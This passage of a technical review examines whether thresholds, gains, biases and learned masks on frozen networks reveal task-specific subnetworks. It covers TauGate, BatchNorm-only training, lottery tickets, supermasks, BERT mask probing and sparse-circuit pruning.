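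A higher threshold can reduce activity even if it isn't tuned to the task. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (2024) reports on 30-layer MNIST networks in which every neuron had the same fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.52, about a third of the neurons were active and accuracy was 93%. A threshold that is fixed and identical across neurons could not have selected neurons for a particular task.

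Also, "28% of gate values" doesn't necessarily mean "a minority of units". With 256 hidden neurons, 28% is an average of about 72 strongly open gates per image. The average doesn't show whether these belong to the same 72 neurons every time, which would make them a candidate subnetwork for rotated digits, or whether the set varies so much that all 256 neurons have strongly open gates for some images.

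### The overlap between upright and rotated masks

Ghasemlou also used the Jaccard index to compare the set of strongly open neurons in networks adapted to upright digits with the set in networks adapted to rotated digits. The index is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share no neurons.

| Layer | Jaccard index, mean ± standard deviation |
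|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.833 ± 0.289 |
| Average of the two | 0.917 ± 0.144 |

Ghasemlou suggests that early layers share low-level features while deeper layers are refined for each mode. The figures for the second layer are consistent with only one set of results for the three seeds (1, 1 and 0.5), although they look like moderate overlap with a lot of variation.

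To see why, let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the amounts by which the three scores fall short of 1. None can be negative, because no Jaccard index exceeds 1.

1. A mean of 0.833 makes the shortfalls average 0.167, so they add up to 0.5.
2. A standard deviation of 0.289 over three seeds makes their squared distances from that average add up to 2 × 0.289² = 0.167.
3. The sum of their squares is therefore 0.167 + 3 × 0.167² = 0.25.
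4. But 0.25 is also the square of their sum, 0.5². The square of a sum equals the sum of the squares plus twice the products d₁d₂, d₁d₃ and d₂d₃, so all three products must be zero.

Only one shortfall can then be above zero, and it must be 0.5. The calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by two for three seeds, because dividing by three would make the reported figures impossible. The bottom row of the table confirms this, because averaging each seed's two layers gives 1, 1 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.917 and a standard deviation of 0.144.

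Rounding in the published figures could not make a near match look exact either. Two different masks over 128 neurons can score at most 127/128, or 0.992, but the two high scores must be above 0.998 to produce the reported numbers. So in two of the three seeds, the upright and rotated networks had exactly the same mask in both layers. All the evidence for mode-specific refinement comes from the second layer of the remaining seed.

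Even in that seed, the thresholds may not have caused the difference. Because the weights are frozen, a given image produces the same first-layer pre-activations in both networks. Only the thresholds could therefore make the first-layer masks differ, and those masks didn't differ. The first layer's gains rescale the inputs to the second layer, so different gains alone could have changed the second-layer mask.

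The perfect scores may not mean much either, because Ghasemlou doesn't give the sizes of the masks or the rule for combining a gate's values on different images into one on/off entry. If the rule was to average each gate over a batch and keep neurons whose average exceeded 0.9, few neurons might pass, and perhaps none in some layers. Software often assigns a score of 1 to two empty sets, since the formula would otherwise divide zero by zero. Tiny masks could also easily produce a score of exactly 0.5, for example if one contained a single neuron and the other contained that neuron and one more. This is only a guess, but the mask sizes would settle it.

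Even with large masks, an overlap score needs a baseline. One is the overlap expected by chance. Another is the overlap between two networks that start from the same frozen weights and adapt to the *same* orientation, but with the training images in a different order. If those masks also sometimes scored 0.5, the one difference in Ghasemlou's experiment could not be attributed to rotation.

### Evidence for the four subnetwork claims

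The experiment provides some evidence about activity and very little about the other claims.

| Claim | What the experiment provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The share of strongly open gates and the overlap of masks | The same share before adaptation, the size of each mask and the neurons in it |
| Sufficiency | The accuracy of the network with soft gates | Accuracy with hard gates, and with only the neurons in the mask left on |
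| Necessity | None | Accuracy after removing the neurons in the mask, compared with removing a random set of equal size |
| Mechanism | None | An account of what particular neurons compute, and a test of it on new images |

The accuracy of 0.850 doesn't show that the neurons in the mask are sufficient, because a soft gate never fully removes a neuron with a positive pre-activation. A gate value of 0.3 doesn't count as strongly open but still passes 30% of the neuron's output, so neurons outside the mask could contribute a good deal to the answer. Hardening the gates would remove these partial contributions, but testing a single subnetwork for rotated digits would also require using the same mask for every rotated image.

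Ghasemlou also omits several settings needed to repeat the experiment, including the sharpness s, the learning rate and the starting values of the thresholds and gains. Ghasemlou doesn't give λ, the weight of the optional sparsity penalty, or say whether the experiment used the penalty. If λ was zero, training didn't directly reward closed gates, and any sparsity would have come from the ReLU network itself or from the classification loss.

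Ghasemlou presents the study as a small proof of concept and concedes that LoRA is more accurate and that the benefits may depend on the setting and the size of the network. The study leaves open where to put thresholds in a large language model and how to make closed gates reduce computing time. The name *Dopamine* refers to brain chemicals that change how readily neurons fire, but Ghasemlou says it is a metaphor and doesn't claim biological realism.

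Filling most of the gaps would take little computing power, since the original experiment ran on built-in Intel graphics. Ghasemlou names a script that regenerates the tables but doesn't say where to find it, and the paper's February 2026 listing has no link to code. Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone would have to guess the missing settings.

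## What gains and biases alone can do in a frozen network

Gains accounted for nearly all of the effect in the rotation experiment, but they were rescaling neurons that had already been trained. A harder test is to freeze the weights at their random starting values and train only each neuron's gain and bias. These experiments show how much gains and biases can do alone, and whether training them switches neurons off even when the training objective doesn't reward sparsity.

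### Training only BatchNorm

Batch normalization, or BatchNorm, is a common component of image classifiers. It first subtracts a pre-activation's average over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a normalised value u. It then multiplies u by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift b, and the ReLU acts on the result. For a positive γ,

ReLU(γu + b) = γ · ReLU(u + b/γ)

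so the scale and shift amount to a gain and a bias. The neuron turns on when u exceeds −b/γ. If γ is negative, the neuron turns on when u is *below* −b/γ, so it can fire on inputs that used to leave it silent. TauGate's gain can't do this, because it acts after the ReLU.

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only the scales and shifts in a set of image classifiers and froze everything else at random values. Their main example is ResNet-110, a 110-layer convolutional network. Such a network applies each neuron at every position in the image, and the neuron's outputs form a channel with one scale and one shift.

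ResNet-110 classified 93.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when all 1.7 million parameters were trained, and 69.5% when only the 8,300 scales and shifts (0.48% of the total) were trained. Guessing would give 10%. Training only the scales and shifts worked better in networks with more random channels. A 14-layer network reached 48%, an 866-layer network reached 82%, and a 14-layer network with 32 times the width reached 73%.

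To test whether a few thousand parameters of any kind would be enough for these results, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights in each channel instead of the scale and shift. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 percentage points lower. Matching the scales and shifts took about 8 random weights per channel in the shallower networks and 16 in the deeper ones. Evidently, a parameter that controls a whole channel improves accuracy more than one that adjusts a single input to it. Trained features improve accuracy further. Small, fully trained ResNets with about as many parameters as the BatchNorm-only networks train beat those networks by as much as 5 to 10 points.

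### Whether training switches channels off unasked

In the BatchNorm-only ResNet-110, 27% of the channels (about 1,100 of roughly 4,150) ended with scales within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% after ordinary training. When Frankle and colleagues set these scales to exactly zero, accuracy did not change. They could also disable between 24% and 38% of the channels in their other networks without changing accuracy.

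A channel with a scale of zero still has its shift, so it contributes the same constant for every image. The test is therefore an ablation that replaces each such channel's output with a constant learned in training. It shows that the other channels and those constants are enough for the network's accuracy.

Frankle and colleagues added no sparsity penalty, but they did use weight decay, which shrinks every trained parameter slightly at each update, including the scales. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) examined similar sparsity in networks with all weights trained and concluded that weight decay, or the closely related L2 penalty, was very likely the cause.

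Weight decay probably isn't the whole cause, since ordinary training used the same amount and left only 4% of the scales near zero. A rough calculation also suggests this. With the usual form of weight decay and the published settings, a scale that had no effect on the loss would shrink to about 4% of its starting value over the 160 epochs. The scales start at random values between 0 and 1, so about 27% of such scales would end below 0.01. Decay alone could therefore explain the observed 27% only if none of the scales affected the loss, in which case the network would have learned nothing. The classification loss must have pushed many scales towards zero as well, and a run without weight decay would show how many.

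When only the scales and shifts were trained, between 28% and 39% of ReLUs output zero more than 99% of the time, compared with at most 10% in fully trained CIFAR-10 networks. Many others were always on, whereas many ReLUs in fully trained networks were on between 10% and 70% of the time. So although each ReLU's state could have varied from image to image, the result was closer to a fixed mask. This makes it easier to identify which channels belong to the subnetwork, but not what they compute, since their filters are still random.

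### What the theorems say

Scales and shifts can in principle do far more than these accuracies suggest. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* that tuning them can turn a large enough random ReLU network into an exact copy of any smaller one, for inputs of bounded size. The random network needs twice as many layers as the network it copies, and every second layer must be much wider.

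A layer of the smaller network with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights. To copy it, we can place d² random neurons between the same inputs and outputs, with shifts so large that every neuron is on for every allowed input. The ReLUs then have no effect, and the block multiplies the input by W₂ΓW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the frozen random weights and Γ is the diagonal matrix of the d² scales. The shifts also add constants to the output, which the next layer's shifts cancel. Each entry of W₂ΓW₁ is a weighted sum of the scales, so copying the layer means solving d² linear equations in d² unknowns, which has a solution with probability 1. A layer of width 100 would need 10,000 random neurons. Because all of them stay on, a frozen network can learn a new function through its scales without selecting a subnetwork.

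Biases have a comparable theorem, but its proof depends on switching neurons off. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, considered a network with one hidden layer, random weights and trainable biases. They proved that, if the layer is wide enough, some choice of biases will approximate any given continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs as closely as desired, with probability as near to 1 as desired. The proof has three steps:

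1. Take an ordinary network that approximates the function, with all its weights and biases freely chosen. Such a network exists by the classical approximation theorems.
2. Draw so many random neurons that some of them almost certainly have nearly the same weights and biases as the neurons of that network.
3. Make the biases of all the other neurons so negative that they never fire.

The proof uses biases only to switch neurons off and leaves the useful neurons with their original random biases, much like theorems on pruning neurons from random networks. To imitate a network with just three hidden neurons to moderate precision, the bound requires about 8 trillion random ones. Williams and colleagues treat the result as a proof of existence and say that it greatly overestimates the width needed in practice. When they trained biases on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, most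 of the improvement came before the width reached 5,000 neurons.

The theorem establishes what biases could do, but gradient training may find a different solution. Chaudhari and Moura (2026) studied the training itself in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, again with one hidden layer and random weights. A small change in a neuron's bias affects the output only if the neuron is on, and by an amount that depends only on its output weight. So as long as no neuron switches on or off for any training input, learning the biases is ordinary linear regression with each input's on/off pattern as its features.

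They then measured how often neurons switched, using a small artificial task with 30 training inputs.

| Hidden neurons | Neurons switched per input | Share of neurons | Difference from regression on the initial patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The last column compares predictions on test inputs. The widest networks learned the task almost entirely with the active sets they started with, by adjusting how much each active neuron contributed. This is nearly the opposite of the strategy in the proof. The result might not carry over to harder tasks or other training settings, because it relies on each bias moving very little. But it means that good accuracy from learned biases isn't by itself evidence that training silenced the unwanted neurons.

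### Biases and masks on the same random neurons

Williams and colleagues also compared learned biases with a learned mask on MNIST. Both versions used the same 10,000 random ReLU neurons in one hidden layer, and both trained 10,000 numbers for 30 epochs. In the mask version, each neuron's output was

ReLU(z) · σ(m/T)

where m is the neuron's learned number and T is a temperature shared by all of them. The gate σ(m/T) doesn't depend on the input. Williams and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.001 during training, so that soft gates gradually became almost hard, and rounded every gate to 0 or 1 for the test.

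The mask reached 91.9% accuracy with about 4,527 neurons on, and the biases reached 93.4%. Biases have an advantage because they can silence a neuron, as a mask does, and also make finer adjustments. Williams and colleagues say more datasets are needed to tell whether the difference is reliable.

Each m started at a random value between −0.01 and 0.01, so rounding the gates before any training would have left about 5,000 neurons on. Training reduced that number by less than a tenth, though Williams and colleagues describe the mask as the sparser solution. The accuracy must have come mostly from *which* neurons stayed on, because an untrained random network performs no better than chance.

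In the bias version, Williams and colleagues used the variance of each neuron's output across the 10,000 test images to decide which neurons counted as "on". With a cut-off of 0.1, about 6,226 neurons were on, and using only those lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 2,800 neurons and have a Jaccard index of 0.36. At low cut-offs, the overlap was greater than chance but smaller than that between two masks trained separately on the same weights. Among neurons that were on in both versions, output variances correlated at 0.50. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the gradual sharpening of the mask, which had no equivalent in bias training.

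The same frozen weights contain at least two different subnetworks that do the task about equally well, and the type of gate influences which one training finds. Training only the mask therefore wouldn't justify calling its 4,527 neurons *the* digit-reading part of the network.

### One set of weights for seven tasks

A threshold or bias can also differ from task to task while the weights stay the same, which is the idea behind TauGate's modes. Williams and colleagues tried this with 32,000 random neurons, using a separate set of 32,000 biases for each of seven image datasets. Six datasets contained handwritten characters from different scripts, and the seventh was Fashion-MNIST. On every dataset except KMNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters, accuracy was close to that of fully trained networks of the same size, which had about 25 million trainable parameters.

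To see whether different tasks used different neurons, they calculated the variance of each neuron's output on each task and grouped neurons with similar profiles. Some groups varied mostly on one task, such as KMNIST or Osmanya, a Somali script. Fewer varied across many or all of the tasks. In every group, a neuron's bias tended to be higher on the tasks where its output varied more, as we would expect if low biases were silencing neurons on the other tasks. This relationship was much stronger in some groups than in others.

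Williams and colleagues warn that a selective neuron isn't necessarily useful. A neuron could vary a lot on one task because it picks up noise that doesn't help classification. They leave the question of function to later work. Switching off the KMNIST group and measuring accuracy on all seven tasks would test this directly.

Williams and colleagues divided each neuron's variances by its largest one before grouping the neurons, so a neuron that barely responds to anything can look as selective as a strongly active one. The images could also produce some of the groups, because a random neuron with an unchanged bias will probably vary more on pictures of clothing than on thin pen strokes, or the reverse. Running the same analysis before training would show how much selectivity the biases added. A single fully trained network that learned a mixture of similar datasets also had task-selective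 neurons, so such groups are not unique to bias training.

### Why thresholds did nothing in the rotation experiment

A random network with learned biases, which set the point where each neuron turns on, reached 93.4% accuracy on MNIST. But learned thresholds did not change the accuracy of Ghasemlou's trained network on rotated digits. No experiment has tested why these results differ, so the explanations below are inferences from differences between the experiments.

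| | TauGate's thresholds alone | Learned biases |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Trained on both orientations | Random |
| Hidden neurons | 128 in each of two layers | 10,000 in one layer |
| Updates | About 235 | About 2,900 |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Adam |
| Accuracy before and after | 83.3%, 83.3% | About 10%, 93.4% |

Selecting neurons works best in a wide layer, where many can be removed. Among 10,000 random neurons, thousands are useless or harmful for a given task, and silencing them helps. A layer of 128 trained neurons probably has few worth removing, especially if training has already adapted them to rotated digits.

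The thresholds received less than a tenth as many updates as the biases, and training time matters in BatchNorm-only training. Frankle and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Rosenfeld and Tsotsos trained two such networks for only ten epochs and reached 61% and 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Frankle and colleagues reached 80% and 70% with 160 epochs and similar numbers of parameters.

Neither width nor training time can be the full explanation, however. In the rotation experiment, bias-only tuning raised accuracy on rotated digits to 0.852 with the same 128-neuron layers and the same single epoch. Nor do trained weights prevent learned shifts from working. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the signal passing between layers.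 Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 66% to 87%, the same as when they trained all the weights.

This leaves the difference between a bias and a threshold as the most likely cause. When a ReLU neuron is on, a small increase in its bias raises its output by the same amount, so the output's gradient with respect to the bias is 1. In the earlier example of a sharp gate, with z two units above the threshold, the gradient with respect to the threshold was about 2,200 times smaller. A bias can also turn on a neuron that was off, which a first-layer threshold cannot do.

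The optimiser could have made this worse. Ghasemlou used stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so a threshold with tiny gradients hardly moves. Williams and colleagues used Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Thresholds trained with Adam might therefore have moved much further in the same 235 updates.

Another possible remedy, suggested by the mask experiment, is to start with a low sharpness and raise it gradually. The gates in that experiment started half open, where the logistic function is steepest, and did not depend on the input, so training could adjust each gate using every image on which its neuron fired. The gates became sharp only later, and Williams and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with sharp gates. A threshold gate can be half open only for inputs near its threshold,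 but a low initial sharpness would at least widen that range early in training.

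## Lottery tickets and masks over untrained weights

Williams and colleagues drew on earlier research into useful subnetworks of untrained networks when they learned a mask over random neurons. That research supports two claims that are easy to confuse with claims about gates on a trained network.

| | Weights under the mask | Weight training afterwards | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | Reset to their random starting values | Yes | A sparse network can learn the task from those starting values |
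| Supermask | Random | None | Some combination of random weights does the task |
| Gate on a trained network | Trained, then frozen | None | The trained features, with the gates, are enough for the task |

A gate on a trained network selects among learned features. Lottery tickets and supermasks are relevant because they show how much a mask can do over untrained weights, which contain no learned features.

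### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without harming its accuracy, but the sparse network that remains is usually hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the starting weights make the difference. Their hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights, in at most the same number of updates. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, and find it in four steps:

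1. Initialise a network at random and record its weights.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that ended up closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their recorded values and train again.

Repeating the cycle, with a fraction of the remaining weights removed each time, gives smaller tickets than removing them all at once.

On MNIST, Frankle and Carbin used a network of 266,000 weights with two hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and tickets matched the full network until about 3.6% of the weights were left. On CIFAR-10, tickets improved the accuracy of three small convolutional networks by up to 3.5 percentage points.

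As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each winning ticket's connections but drew new random starting weights. On MNIST, the accuracy of these controls fell below the original network's when 21% of the weights remained, whereas the winning tickets' accuracy didn't fall below it until 2.9% remained. Zhou, Lan and colleagues later found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) that new starting weights work well if they keep the signs of the old ones, even if all the weights in a layer have the same size.

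A winning ticket is evidence about which sparse networks can learn. It doesn't show which parts of the original trained network performed the task, because the ticket's weights are trained again. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, but described this as untested.

### Random tickets

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether the choice of connections depends on the task, using the image classifiers ResNet-32 and VGG-19. In one check, they chose the connections using CIFAR-10 data with random labels and the pixels within each image shuffled, then trained the ticket on the real data. In the other, they moved the kept connections to random positions within the same layer before training. Neither change lowered the final accuracy.

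This suggests that only the share of weights kept in each layer mattered. Su and colleagues therefore set these shares by a simple rule and picked the connections at random. With 90% of VGG-19's weights removed, these random tickets reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.7% for both the lottery ticket and the full network. With 95% removed, both kinds of ticket reached 93.4%. So a reader could learn nothing about the task from the individual connections in these networks' tickets.

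Other tickets do depend on which connections are kept. Su and colleagues found that tickets passed their checks if the weights were reset to values from partway through training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports tickets in a smaller ResNet that clearly outperform versions with the connections shuffled within each layer.

*Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse* (Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz, 2023) explains that a sparse random network can imitate a target network if every connection the target needs is present somewhere, and that extra copies of each neuron make this more likely. If a share p of connections is missing at random, all k copies of a connection are missing with probability pᵏ. To have a 99% chance of at least one, we need 7 copies when half the connections are missing, 44 when 90% are missing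 and 459 when 99% are missing. Careful selection should therefore matter most in extremely sparse networks, where random connections are likely to fail.

### Supermasks

Zhou and colleagues also applied a lottery-ticket mask to a network's untrained starting weights. The network classified nearly 40% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with about 10% by chance. They used the term "supermask" for a mask that makes an untrained network perform better than chance.

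Their explanation is that "masking is training". Training has often been shrinking the weights that end up close to zero, so setting them to zero moves them in the direction they were already going. To test this, they froze a removed weight at zero only if training had shrunk it, and otherwise froze it at its starting value. The resulting tickets did as well as ordinary ones, and better when few weights remained.

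These first masks came from a trained copy of the network. Zhou and colleagues then learned masks directly, giving each frozen random weight a number m and keeping the weight with probability σ(m) on each pass. The best masks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. The best results rose to 98.0% and 76.5% when they gave all the random weights in a layer the same magnitude and scaled up the kept weights to compensate for the missing ones. The same networks with trained weights reached 97.7% and 78.3%.

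Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the random draws with a ranking. Their algorithm, edge-popup, works as follows:

1. Give every frozen weight a score.
2. In the forward pass, use only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top 30%.
3. In the backward pass, update the scores of all the weights, including the unused ones, so that an unused weight can return.

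A hard ranking has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats the on/off switch as if its output were simply the score. This substitution is called a straight-through estimator. Consider a weight w that carries the output h of one neuron into the pre-activation z of another. If L is the loss and α the learning rate, the update is

change in score = −α · (∂L/∂z) · h · w

Ordinary gradient descent would change the weight by −α · (∂L/∂z) · h. Edge-popup changes the score by that amount times w, so the score rises when gradient descent would push the weight away from zero and falls when it would pull the weight towards zero. Edge-popup therefore uses the same training signal as gradient descent, but it can only keep or drop each weight.

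On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, a mask that kept 30% of the random weights in a network called Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy. ResNet-34, a smaller network, reached the same accuracy with 21.8 million trained weights, slightly more than the 20.6 million random weights the mask kept. Training all of Wide ResNet-50's weights gave 78.1%. The random weights in each layer again all had the same magnitude, and drawing them from a normal distribution instead lowered the masked network's accuracy to 68.0%.

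On CIFAR-10, edge-popup did best when it kept 30% to 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest when half of the weights stay. Supermasks can thus be much denser than winning tickets, so comparing sizes is useful when a mask's function might come from selecting among random weights.

Selecting among random weights can work even if no connections are removed. In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) gave each connection a few fixed random values and learned only which one to use. On MNIST, two values per connection gave 97.0% accuracy and eight gave 98.2%.

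### Masking weights can copy any network

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved that masking weights is about as powerful as training them. For any target ReLU network with bounded weights, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide will almost certainly contain a subnetwork that matches the target's output as closely as desired on all inputs of bounded size. The width needed grows only polynomially with the target's size, the input dimension and the precision. The subnetwork has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor.

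The proof copies the target one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.6. A ReLU passes only positive values, so we split the product in two:

0.6x = ReLU(0.6x) − ReLU(−0.6x)

The first half needs a random neuron whose incoming weight from x is close to 0.6 and whose outgoing weight is close to 1. Deleting its other incoming weights leaves a neuron that computes roughly ReLU(0.6x). The second half needs a neuron with weights close to −0.6 and −1. If the random weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and we accept errors of up to 0.05, about one neuron in 800 fits each description, so a layer of 5,000 random neurons has a better than 99% chance of containing both. Repeating this for every input and adding the results in the next layer copies a whole target neuron, which is why the random network needs twice the depth.

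*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that later proofs reduced the extra width to a logarithmic factor and extended the result to convolutional networks. The theorem guarantees only that a good mask exists. Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask. The same is true of the best weights.

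### Masking neurons is much weaker

The survey by Liu and colleagues credits Malach and colleagues with proving that removing whole neurons is equivalent to optimising the weights. In fact, they proved a much weaker result for neurons. It concerns a random network with one hidden layer, whose masked output is

y = Σ uᵢ · bᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x)

Here wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, uᵢ is its outgoing weight, and bᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps the neuron and 0 if not. The mask can't change wᵢ, so each neuron contributes either its original random feature or nothing. Setting each outgoing weight to uᵢ or 0 would give the same network, so a neuron mask can do no more than a trained linear readout of the same random features.

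With enough random neurons, choosing which ones to keep can do as much as training the readout weights. Suppose we know the outgoing weights that a good readout would use. We draw many groups of random neurons, keep the neurons whose outgoing weights are close to those values, and average over the groups. The result matches the trained readout up to an overall scale.

Malach and colleagues cite an earlier proof that such a readout can't approximate even a single ReLU neuron on normally distributed inputs unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This limit also applies to neuron masks but not to weight masks.

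This result is compatible with Williams and colleagues' theorem, in which silencing neurons in one random layer is enough to approximate any continuous function, because that theorem allows an enormous width. For a neuron mask to work, the layer must contain neurons whose parameters are all nearly right. Suppose each random parameter has a one in ten chance of being close enough. A neuron with one input has three parameters (an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight), so about one in 1,000 such neurons will do. A neuron that takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input has 786 parameters, so the chance is one in 10⁷⁸⁶. A weight mask avoids this problem by assembling the neuron from parts that each need only two suitable weights. Williams and colleagues expect that combining Malach and colleagues' neuron theorem with known results on random features would give a result similar to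 theirs.

The MNIST experiments fit this picture. The neuron mask reached 91.9% accuracy with 10,000 random neurons to choose from, while Zhou and colleagues' basic weight mask reached 95.3% in a network with only 400 hidden neurons. But the weight mask had 266,000 switches to set rather than 10,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking weights instead of neurons.

The same algebra applies to a trained network, with learned features in place of random ones. Applying a fixed mask or gains to the last hidden layer can do no more than retraining the output weights. In Ghasemlou's network, each gain rescales all ten of a neuron's output weights together, so the 128 gains in the last hidden layer have much less freedom than the 1,280 output weights.

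The theorem only partly covers threshold gates, because raising τ changes how a neuron responds to its pre-activation. It is also limited to networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, gates in the first layer can change what second-layer neurons detect.

Neuron masks are less able than weight masks to build a new function, which is an advantage for interpretation. But Malach and colleagues proved that a neuron mask over a wide enough random layer can still fit any finite training set, whatever its labels, under a standard condition on the inputs.

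### The random-network control

A supermask's accuracy can't come from anything the network learned, because the network's weights are random. Learning the mask is a form of training, and it builds the function by selecting which weights to keep. The same could happen in a trained network, so a mask that works there may have built the function instead of finding it.

An experimenter can tell these apart by learning the same kind of mask on a randomly initialised copy of the network, with the same data, sparsity penalty and training time. If the mask on the trained network is much more accurate at the same size, or much smaller at the same accuracy, the trained weights must have contributed something. If the two masks match in both accuracy and size, the result is little evidence of what the network had learned.

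Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, ran a version of this control on BERT, a Google language model with 110 million parameters. They tested whether BERT captures parts of speech, grammatical links between words (dependency parsing) and which words are names (named entity recognition). Researchers usually use a probe for this, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values, but the probe may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead learned a mask over BERT's frozen neurons, together with a simple output layer for each task.

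They did this for the pre-trained model and for two randomised versions, one that kept only the pre-trained word embeddings and one that was random throughout. The table compares the masks with a conventional probe with one hidden layer. The scores are percentages, and each task has a different standard measure.

| Task | Method | Pre-trained | Random except embeddings | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
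| Parts of speech | Neuron mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Neuron mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Neuron mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The mask scored highest on parts of speech, but its score was only 6 points lower in the control, which randomised everything except the embeddings. Cao and colleagues note that a task based mainly on word type needs little context, so the embeddings already provide much of the information needed. The parsing score was lower, but it fell by 33 points in the control, which is much stronger evidence that BERT's layers had learned something relevant. The output layer was trained in every version, so the control also accounts for its contribution.

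Cao and colleagues conclude that a mask is less able than a probe to learn a task by itself. The scores clearly support this only for named entities in the fully random model, where the mask scored 22 points lower than the probe. On parts of speech, the mask scored slightly higher than the probe in both randomised versions. The masks did learn much less than full training could have. On parsing in the fully random model, the mask scored 39.8%, compared with 74.5% from training all the weights.

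The control's result also depends on the strength of the penalty that favours small subnetworks. With a penalty 125 times as strong, the named-entity score on the pre-trained model fell from 87.9% to 50.7%, below the 57.6% for the version that kept only the embeddings. The order also reversed for parts of speech, but not for parsing. Cao and colleagues regard this penalty as too strong. The same penalty can also leave different numbers of neurons, so a stricter control would compare the accuracies of subnetworks of the same size.

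In the pre-trained model, each task's subnetwork was concentrated in particular layers, with part-of-speech tagging lowest, then parsing, then named entity recognition. In the version that kept only the embeddings, the subnetworks were spread evenly across the layers, so training the mask doesn't explain the ordering on its own.

Giving a mask fewer switches also limits what it can build. When Cao and colleagues used a single switch for each of 72 large blocks of weights, the subnetworks still scored highly on parts of speech and parsing. Seventy-two on/off choices can hold very little information about grammar, so most of that performance must have come from the pre-trained weights and the output layer.

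## Learning a fixed mask over the neurons of a trained network

Cao and colleagues' masks gave evidence that BERT's layers had learned something about grammar, but the subnetworks were far too large for a person to read. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, also learned masks, but for language models they had trained with very few nonzero weights.

Learning a fixed mask is the most developed use of thresholded gates on frozen weights. The threshold applies to a learned score for each neuron, not to its pre-activation, so the mask does not change with the input.

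### The sparse network

The models are small transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each entry is a channel. Attention blocks move information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP blocks are ordinary layers of neurons that process each token separately. Both kinds of block read from some channels and add their results to others.

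After every training update, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages spreading one concept over many channels.

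The mask covers more than neurons. A "node" can be an MLP neuron, a channel that a block reads, a channel that a block writes to, or an activation inside an attention block. An "edge" is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

### The pruning algorithm

For each task, Gao and colleagues find a subnetwork, or circuit, as follows:

1. Give every node a score m, which starts near 0.1 and must stay between −1 and 1.
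2. Switch a node on if its score is positive and off otherwise. A node that is off outputs its average over the pretraining text.
3. Calculate the loss, which is the error on the task plus a fixed price for each node that is on.
4. Update the scores using a substitute for the gradient.
5. After training, search by bisection for the number of nodes that gives exactly the target task loss, normally 0.15.
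6. Fit one scale and one shift to the logits, the output numbers that determine the model's probabilities.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The penalty starts at 0.0001 per node, so removing 1,000 nodes lowers the total loss if the task loss rises by less than 0.1.

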